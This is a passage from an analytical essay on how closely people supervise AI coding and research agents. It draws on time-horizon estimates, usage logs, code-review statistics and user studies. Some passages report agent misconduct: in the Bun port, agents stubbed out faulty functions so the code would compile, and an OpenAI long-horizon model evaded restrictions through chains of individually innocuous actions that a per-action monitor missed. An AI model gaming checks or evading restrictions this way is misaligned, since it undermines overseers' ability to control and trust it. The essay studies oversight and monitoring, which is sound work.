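960 × (1/99)^1.18 ≈ 4 minutes

Naam gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours, so the table also shows the results with that figure.

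| Success rate | Horizon if the 80% figure is 3 h 6 min | Horizon if it is 4 h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last row is extrapolated far beyond the data. A difference of less than an hour in the 80% horizon more than doubles the 99% horizon. The 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure. If it were 24 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would *fall* to under 2 minutes. Fithian's result adds to the uncertainty, because the 4-minute estimate lies in the range where difficulty hardly changes with length. If a model does about equally well on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, its 99% horizon could be almost anywhere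 between them, or outside that range.

The general pattern is more believable than the 4-minute figure. Two developers can use the same model and want checks at very different intervals. One is writing an internal tool and can accept sending back one result in five, so she can hand over tasks that represent about three hours of human work. The other is changing how the shop charges its customers and wants no more than one unchecked result in a hundred to fail, which on this curve limits him to a few minutes of human work at a time. A few minutes might cover one edit and a test run, while three hours would probably cover the whole bug fix and the February test. The first developer therefore checks turns or whole tasks, while the second has a reason to check something close to single actions.

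The 99% horizon, though, describes small tasks that a user hands over one at a time. It can't show where in a long task a check would do the most good, so it doesn't imply that the second developer should interrupt a sixteen-hour task every four minutes. The task would divide into about 230 pieces of roughly that length. If each piece independently succeeded 99% of the time, all of them would succeed only about 10% of the time, yet the curve puts success on the whole task at 50%. The agent presumably repairs some of its own mistakes along the way, as it did in action 5 of the bug fix.

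A 50% horizon reflects an average success rate across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR's tracker reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns a failed task will therefore often get another failure. A user who knows in advance which tasks the agent can do would do better, checking some kinds of work closely and others hardly at all.

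People aren't 99% reliable on long tasks either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The result is sensitive to how well METR's testers did, and a contractor who gives up on an unfamiliar test task might well finish it in a real job. But the comparison makes sense for a user who would otherwise hire someone. Employers also review contractors' work, usually without approving every command.

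METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it measures, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. If that's right, the 4-minute horizon would reach an hour after nearly four doublings. That would take about 11 months if horizons double every 89 days, 15 months if they double every four months, and just over two years if they double every 196 days. The developer who wants 99% success would then have much less reason to check single actions in well-specified software work, but would reach that point later than the developer who accepts 80%.

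## What usage logs show about human intervention

Time horizons show what people could hand over to an agent, but we need records of real use to find out how much they do hand over and how often they step in. The fullest public account is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, time every turn and count interruptions. But it is only one product, used overwhelmingly for programming. The second is Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the study looks at 998,481 tool calls one at a time. Privacy rules also keep Anthropic's staff from reading the transcripts, so Claude made the judgements the study needed, such as how complex a task was or whether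 a person took part.

### How long agents work before they stop

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic gives two likely reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people who had spent the holidays on hobby projects went back to more tightly defined work.

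Better models probably explain only part of the rise, since it continued smoothly through several model releases instead of jumping at each one. People may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks, and the product itself kept improving. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a request for a one-line change produces a short turn however capable the model is.

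Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it compares the longest turns in its logs, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable and that the gap is smaller than it looks, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and agents usually work faster.

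The better evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what we would expect under the temporary version of the mirroring argument, in which people correct the agent less as it makes fewer mistakes. But the employees also had four more months of practice, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. The average also doesn't account for session length. If sessions got shorter, people may have intervened just as often per action.

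Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. Its data come from companies that use Claude Code, and Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that measures the work of engineering teams. It found a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median could not have been closer to Anthropic's. The 94 minutes include time when the agent was only waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because an automated build hadn't finished, and another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. A long turn can therefore contain few decisions worth checking.

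Jellyfish Research also credits a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with longer runs, but its chart doesn't clearly show this. The 99.9th percentile run length for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minute range for Opus 4.6.

### What counts as typical use

Nearly all turns are short, but that doesn't mean agents do nearly all their work in short turns. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes:

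999 × 45 seconds ≈ 749 minutes

1 × 45 minutes = 45 minutes

45 / (749 + 45) ≈ 6%

The long turn is 0.1% of the turns but about 6% of the working time.

This example leaves out medium-length turns, which matter more. The percentiles from Jellyfish Research allow a rough estimate that includes them. The table below divides 1,000 turns at those percentiles and assumes that each turn lasts the geometric mean of its range's endpoints, except the longest, which counts as 94 minutes, its minimum possible length.

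| Turns | Length | Share of turns | Estimated share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 500 | 1 minute | 50% | 17% |
| Next 450 | 1 to 8 minutes | 45% | 44% |
| Next 40 | 8 to 27 minutes | 4% | 20% |
| Next 9 | 27 to 94 minutes | 0.9% | 16% |
| Longest | 94 minutes or more | 0.1% | 3% |

On these assumptions, the longest 5% of turns take up about 39% of the time. Write t for the length of a turn and n for the number of turns. The average turn lasts

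Σt / n ≈ 3 minutes

but the average minute of work falls inside a turn of length

Σt² / Σt ≈ 15 minutes

because a 50-minute turn contains fifty of those minutes and a one-minute turn contains only one. Waiting time inflates the second figure, so 15 minutes may be too high for time in which the agent is actually doing something.

Long turns' share of agent work is different again when measured in commits (saved sets of code changes) instead of minutes. In the data from Jellyfish Research, turns above the 99.9th percentile of length produced 0.404 commits each, against 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. The long turns produced about 20 times as many commits but lasted at least 23 times as long, since turns in the lower group average at most about four minutes. They therefore don't produce more commits per minute, although Jellyfish Research describes long-running agents as more productive.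 If turns of middling length produce at least as many commits as short ones, the longest 0.1% of turns account for no more than about 2% of all commits.

This matters for the claim that training should resemble use, because a company that trains on a random sample of turns will get mostly jobs that take a minute or two, while one that samples individual actions will get many more actions from long runs. The API half of Anthropic's study samples individual actions, and Anthropic notes that it overrepresents agents that make many tool calls in a row. The logs therefore support the claim that people use models step by step if we count turns, but counting hours leads to the opposite conclusion.

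### From approving actions to interrupting them

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users tend to turn on full auto-approve more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

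Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad action before it happens. Once they let the agent run, they have to notice a problem and stop it themselves.

This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some may only be changing a default setting they never liked. They may also be unusually heavy users who preferred auto-approve from the start. The auto-approve data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day.

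Even among users with 750 sessions of experience, only a minority of sessions use full auto-approve. In the rest, the user approves at least some actions, though logs can't show whether they read a command before approving it.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), allows a rough comparison of how often each kind of check happens. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100. If people interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt about once every 110 actions (10 / 0.09).

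| Kind of check | Roughly how often |
|---|---|
| Approving each action | Every action |
| Replying when the agent stops | Every 10 actions |
| Interrupting during a turn | Every 110 actions |

The differences are large, but only their rough size is informative, because these averages come from two different samples and interrupted turns may be longer or shorter than others. A user who has switched on auto-approve still responds to the agent about every ten actions and rarely in between, which is much closer to scoring each turn than to scoring each action.

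In the API data, humans were less involved in harder work. They had some form of involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

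"Human involvement" is a much looser category than approval, however, and the percentages are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can also contain a message from a person who isn't directing the agent, for example when the agent's job is to moderate that message. Some human review may be missing from the data, because a customer's staff can check the results later in software that Anthropic can't see.

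People seem to give agents more freedom where mistakes matter less, at least at the extremes. Claude scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a user who wanted to approve only those would review about one action in 125.

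Anthropic argues on this basis that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the agents and benefits from less friction, but its data suggest that people often stop approving each action when they have the choice. The data don't show whether they catch as many mistakes afterwards.

Jellyfish Research's telemetry seems to show a sharper drop in supervision. Jellyfish Research defines supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved, and counts 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Much of this difference may be arithmetic, since one minute of typing is 50% of a turn if the agent then works for one minute, but about 1% if it works for 94 minutes. Jellyfish Research also can't tell an interruption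 from a message that just adds context, so its figures are weak evidence about whether people watch long runs.

### Who decides, and why work stops

Human messages aren't the only thing that breaks up an agent's work. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and on the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were these:

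| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
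| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first reason for interrupting, to supply missing context or corrections, closely resembles grading steps, and missing context isn't necessarily the agent's mistake. If this reason accounts for 32% of interruptions and people interrupt 9% of turns, they supply context or corrections during about 3% of turns. Changed requirements, which several benchmarks with simulated users test, account for 5% of interruptions. People can also change their minds in the next message, which this count doesn't include.

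The agent's reasons for stopping fit the permanent version of the mirroring argument better. In nearly half of the stops, the agent offered the user a choice or asked what a request meant, and a more capable agent might still leave such decisions to the user. But the number of questions depends partly on how the company trained the model. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary. Another company could train its model to ask less, and its logs would show fewer human checkpoints. A company that copies the pattern in its own logs is therefore partly copying its earlier training decisions.

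The June study measures more directly which decisions people make themselves. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning (such as choosing an approach or deciding when the work is finished) and execution (such as picking the files to edit and the commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. In the shop example, the developer decided that there should be a test for February, and the agent decided which function to edit.

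People who kept control of execution still didn't respond to every action. The agent took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, compared with about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Users who controlled execution presumably put detailed instructions in their prompts and then let the agent carry them out.

Scores for individual actions therefore mostly apply to decisions that users leave to the agent. A company can still have a good reason to score these decisions, since the user may never check them, but then the scoring adds a check that real use lacks instead of resembling real use.

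People who know more about a task also let the agent do more between messages. A prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. When Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, task values, months, occupations and models, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, or roughly 41% in total. The raw difference is 140%, so most of it seems to come from what experts work on and which models they use. Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task, not experience with Claude Code.

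All the turn lengths, interruptions and decisions in the two Claude Code studies come from interactive sessions. The June study excludes non-interactive use, such as runs started by a script, although Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. People are least likely to step in during those runs, so the figures probably overstate how much people intervene across all use of Claude Code.

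### Interventions in longer research tasks

Records from another provider, OpenAI, cover longer tasks that its own researchers gave to AI agents. For a September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether the other agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would take a person. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. The figures exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome.

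People therefore intervened at least once in most of these successful runs. But one message during a task with hundreds of actions counts the same as constant correction, so the figure doesn't measure how closely people followed the work. OpenAI says agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. That may be true, but a record of interventions can't show how many of the tasks would have succeeded without them.

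In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reports that the same agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their unaided success rate is 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and the July figure was about the same as the average since January. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate is about three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least an order of magnitude harder than the benchmarks indicate. He also notes that in Anthropic's chart of its own AI research, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

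The gap between 15 minutes and three hours probably has another cause. Nobody can help an agent during a METR test, but a researcher may step in on a task the agent would have finished anyway, out of impatience or because of a new idea. Suppose agents could complete 90% of a set of tasks alone, and researchers stepped in on a fifth of the tasks at random. The agents would complete only 72% unaided (0.9 × 0.8), although they were capable of 90%. Naam's 15 minutes therefore reflects both what agents can do and how researchers like to work, so it doesn't show whether the temporary or the permanent version of the mirroring argument is right.

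Naam adjusted newer figures, which OpenAI published in November, for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, and got an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Success rates on longer tasks had improved much more than that suggests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that unaided success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers who can accept frequent failures now have more reason to leave an agent alone for a long task, but those who need 80% success are still limited to short ones.

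Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which averages like these don't show. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and hand over more of those, the rate of unaided success rises even if the models don't improve.

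The amount of agent work now limits how closely people can watch it. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours of agent time a day. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent time. About two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

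Few people elsewhere work like this, since the median researcher's use in October would have cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. But at that volume, a person could hardly approve every action unless the agents spent most of their time waiting. People still need to correct the agents' work, because TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix. Much of the checking therefore has to happen after the agent stops.

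## Which human checks remain when agents run in the background

A background agent works, often on a remote machine, while its user does something else. In the interactive Claude Code sessions that Anthropic logged, someone was usually around to answer a question or stop a bad command. People check background work mostly before it starts and after it ends, and software does some of the checking in between. Background work is the hardest case for the argument that step-level supervision mirrors real use, because nobody is there to respond to individual actions.

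### From assignment to pull request

If the developer in the shop example hands the missing-orders bug to a background agent, the assignment has to include answers to questions the agent would otherwise ask along the way, such as whose time zone decides when the month ends. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, recommends writing a contract before every run. The contract states the task's goal and limits, which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, when it must stop, what evidence it must bring back and when it must call a person. A line putting the invoices off limits would have ruled out action 3, the bad edit to the shared date function. But the developer would have to think of the invoices in advance, whereas someone watching the agent only has to notice the edit.

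The agent then starts work on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a remote server, with its own copy of the shop's code. Nobody approves its searches, edits or test runs. Approval matters less here because a bad edit to the copy doesn't affect customers. Working on a copy doesn't protect against actions the agent can take outside the machine, such as sending an email.

When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can examine before it goes into the main version. Automated tests run, and an AI reviewer may leave comments. A person then approves the change, asks for more work or closes the request. If the reviewer wants a test for February, for example, the agent starts another turn. Some companies also let software approve certain pull requests, which removes the last human check on those changes.

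| Check in an interactive session | What happens to it in the background |
|---|---|
| Approving an action before it runs | Passes to software: fixed permissions or a monitoring program |
| Interrupting the agent | Mostly disappears, unless a monitoring program pauses the run and alerts the user |
| Answering the agent's questions | Moves to the start, into the assignment |
| Replying to the agent's report | Moves to the end, and may come hours later |
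| Reading the code before the merge | Remains, though software shares the work |

Losing the first check may matter less than it seems. Osmani calls approval fatigue the typical failure of supervised work, because after a while all approvals feel the same. He divides autonomy into six levels. At level 1, the agent asks before doing anything consequential. At level 2, the user hands over a bounded task but stays close enough to interrupt. At level 5, a manager agent gives work to other agents and calls a person only when something goes wrong. He thinks most software work is now at level 2, though this is a practitioner's impression and he gives no measurement.

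He also warns against letting the agent's own summary replace the review, and wants reviewers to get the code changes, test results, logs and known gaps as well.

### Cloud agents at Cursor

In *The third era of AI software development*, Truell (2026) reports that agents on remote machines created 35% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally as of February 2026. Truell, who co-founded Cursor, expected such agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year. He contrasts them with agents that people direct in real time, which "keep the developer in the loop at every step". That is close to the first premise of the mirroring argument, and he thinks the period in which most work is done this way may last less than a year.

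Cursor sells cloud agents, and Truell's post came out the day after Cursor launched a new version of them. Its own engineers are probably keener on them than most developers are. The 35% is a share of pull requests, so a one-line fix counts as much as a new feature.

People who run agents in the background often have several going at once. In Cursor's usage data, 86.6% of the most engaged group of users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile.

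People can still exchange many messages with agents that work in the background. Cursor's figures for June 2026 include conversations with cloud agents that lasted 12 turns or more. The last row of the table below is the product of the two rates above it.

| | One turn | 12 or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that open a pull request | about 33% | over 80% |
| Opened pull requests that merge | 67% | 59% |
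| Conversations that lead to merged code | about 22% | at least 47% |

Long conversations were about twice as likely to end in merged code. It's tempting to credit the human feedback, but the same pattern could appear if the extra turns did nothing at all. Say that agents open a pull request on 80% of suitable tasks and 10% of unsuitable ones, however many messages they get. Users see after the first turn which kind of task they have, and drop most of the unsuitable ones. If a third of the one-turn conversations are about suitable tasks, and all of the long ones are, then:

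One turn: 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 10% ≈ 33%

12 or more turns: 80%

These made-up numbers reproduce Cursor's first row without any benefit from human turns. The pull request could also be the reason a conversation got longer, if the agent opened it after one turn and the user then asked for changes. And some one-turn conversations were probably only questions about the code.

The lower merge rate doesn't show that human turns do harm, either, because hard tasks probably take more turns and fail review more often. To measure the effect of the turns, Cursor would have to give agents the same tasks and randomly choose which agents get human replies.

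### One engineer and 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a far larger background job with one engineer in charge. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner, who created it, used Claude agents to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors automatically. The move took 11 days, with about 64 agents working at the peak. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used one of its unreleased models.

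Much of the human judgement came before the agents wrote any Rust. Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude about how to translate Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner read over the results. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

The project used about 50 workflows, most of them with the same loop. One agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner read the outputs as they came in, and when he found a problem he had Claude change the loop instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a folder started using version-control commands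 that disrupted each other's work, so he banned those commands. When agents later got code to compile by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

Sumner watched individual steps to improve the process that produced them, which looks more like training than step-by-step use. When a developer interrupts an agent, the correction applies to that run. Sumner's new rules applied to every agent that went through the loop afterwards, much as a low score makes a model less likely to repeat an action in later attempts.

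He could only have watched a small part of it. The pull request added more than a million lines in 11 days:

1,000,000 / (11 × 24) ≈ 3,800 lines an hour, day and night

Before merging, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read a lot of the code alongside the original. He also relied on Bun's existing test suite, which has more than 60,000 tests on Linux, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

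The merged code still contained 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now didn't. One came from a temporary size limit, marked with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. That never happened, so the limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which real projects exceeded. In another, a line that looked the same in both languages ran in Rust's debug builds but was missing from the released program. The team has fixed all 19. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand.

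A software port suits this way of working unusually well. The old program already defined the right behaviour for nearly everything, so the work involved few of the decisions that are left to people under the permanent version of the mirroring argument. A new feature has no old version to compare it with, and the person who asks agents for it usually has to write the tests as well.

### More code than people can review

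Most companies don't have a million ready-made checks and rely more on colleagues reading each other's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

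The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The percentages suggest that people were paying less attention, but the growth in volume changes the picture. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026. If the starting percentages apply to early 2025, they divide up roughly like this:

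| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

He et al. found that people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that got no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, even though there was far more code to review, and approvals without comment roughly doubled.

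AI-written pull requests were just as likely to get a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Volume therefore seems to explain the missing reviews better than trust in AI does.

The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and code can get harder to maintain without failing. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

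*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider sample of 224 organisations. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had such a review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. However, their work already got less review than most in early 2024, when their rate was about 50% and the study had not yet detected any AI-written pull requests.

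*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone else. The contributor may still have read every line, or even approved every action while the agent worked. Pull request records don't show checks made during a run, and session logs don't show those made afterward.

### Software that checks every action

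Human review has also become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has since published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For most of the rest, Claude does large pieces of the work under close human direction, which is one level lower on the index.

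According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The index therefore measures who does most of a task, not how often anyone checks it. A person supervising a task that Claude leads might check it every ten minutes or only at the end.

The same announcement gives clearer figures on checks by software. About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time, and a monitoring program screens every action before it runs. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second program checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 a week reach people through this system. These are the company's own figures, though Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over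 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see its internal systems and data.

Even with 30,000 agents, a software monitor checks every action. A defender of the mirroring argument could say that AI use is still step by step, with software checking each step instead of the user. A process reward model that scores each action is arguably more like this monitor than like a developer who replies every ten actions.

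But this defence replaces the people in the first premise with a program that judges something different. Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.002% of decisions, while the annotators of *AgentProcessBench* faulted 14.0% of steps even in successful question-answering runs. The agents and tasks differ, but a gap this large probably comes mainly from the purpose of the check. Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch threats, so it can allow a pointless search or a clumsy edit. Training that resembled this check would penalise a few forbidden actions and leave nearly all others unscored.

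Checking actions one at a time can also miss violations that span several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions through a series of actions that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. It then restored limited access.

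Autonomy can therefore shrink as well as grow. When the model returned, the monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This restores a human check during a long run, though software triggers it. The first version erred on the side of pausing, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt less often without weakening the safeguards.

Not every kind of step score has this weakness. The reward model in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* takes in the whole trajectory so far, so unlike a grader who sees each action on its own, it could in principle give a low score to the action that completes a forbidden sequence.

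OpenAI also supports the idea behind the second premise, that models do better when their preparation resembles their use. It argues that evaluations should match the length of real trajectories. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them on this helped. But these long runs involve little human input, so preparation that resembles them would include practice on long trajectories, which doesn't favour feedback at every step.

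### Whether a final review is a step

If a training episode covers one task and the user gives one verdict at the end, merging or closing a pull request resembles outcome supervision. For a team that merges forty pull requests a week, each one is also a step in building the product, and reviewers' comments on one can shape the next. But the mirroring argument depends on a step in real use also being a step in training. If every task counted as a step, anyone who used an agent twice would be using it step by step, and the argument's first premise could hardly be false.

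A review that sends the agent back to work starts a second turn, which makes the interaction closer to training that scores each turn. But at the company in He and colleagues' study, people commented on only about 21% of pull requests by April 2026, and some of those comments probably didn't ask for changes.

In one respect, a final review could resemble step-level supervision more closely than live supervision does. Graders also usually work on finished trajectories, so a reviewer who read a background run's log action by action would be doing much the same thing. OpenAI has made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and people at Anthropic may read the 50 or so transcripts that reach them each week in this way.

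Truell says Cursor's cloud agents return recordings and live previews so that people can judge the output "without reconstructing each session from scratch". A developer who reviewed the shop bug this way would see that the missing orders are back, but might never learn that the agent broke the invoices first.

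## What interviews, surveys and user studies add

Logs record when a developer interrupts an agent, but not why or whether it helped, so researchers have watched developers at work and questioned them. The samples are mostly small, nearly all the participants are programmers, and some of the agents date from early 2025. But the studies help separate three reasons people stay involved: they don't trust the agent, they discover what they want only as the work progresses, or they are accountable for the result. Better models reduce distrust, the basis for the temporary version of the mirroring argument, but may leave the other two reasons in place.

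### Watching, waiting and reviewing

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 developers with at least three years' experience spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects. The developers used their usual agents, mostly Claude Code or Codex, and thought aloud, then drew diagrams of how they supervise an agent. Park and colleagues compared the diagrams with an older model of how people supervise automated systems such as autopilots, in which the person monitors the machine while it runs.

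The developers did some monitoring too, but they described waiting and reviewing finished work as separate stages. While the agent worked, one planned the next task and another watched YouTube. Some alternated between reading the agent's output and doing something else, and stopped the agent if it looked badly wrong when they returned. All of them knew a researcher was watching, which would normally make people look more diligent, so waiting is probably at least as common when nobody is there.

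To look beyond these sessions, Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. In the 30 threads they read first, they marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents. Of these, 366 were about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. The counts show what people write about, in threads chosen for having many such passages, and watching an agent may be dull to write about. Still, the pattern agrees with the diagrams.

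It also agrees with what developers said a year earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. They set limits in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed the output. Most of their tasks were small, so a run was often over before watching could have helped. Two also found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

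In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite. The 19 Microsoft developers they observed followed the agent live after 84% of their prompts. But most of these developers had never used a coding agent before, and nearly all were working by remote control on a researcher's computer during a video call, with little else to do. People who watch a new tool closely for an hour may well stop after a month. In Anthropic's logs, experienced users turn on auto-approve more often, which also suggests this.

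### How often developers want to be asked

Developers who don't watch an agent may still want it to consult them. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened, so at most eight could have wanted a check at every action. Shukla and colleagues also cite an experiment with 48 participants by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end. Both results favour checking less often than every action but more than once per task, as with the control points that Wang and colleagues propose.

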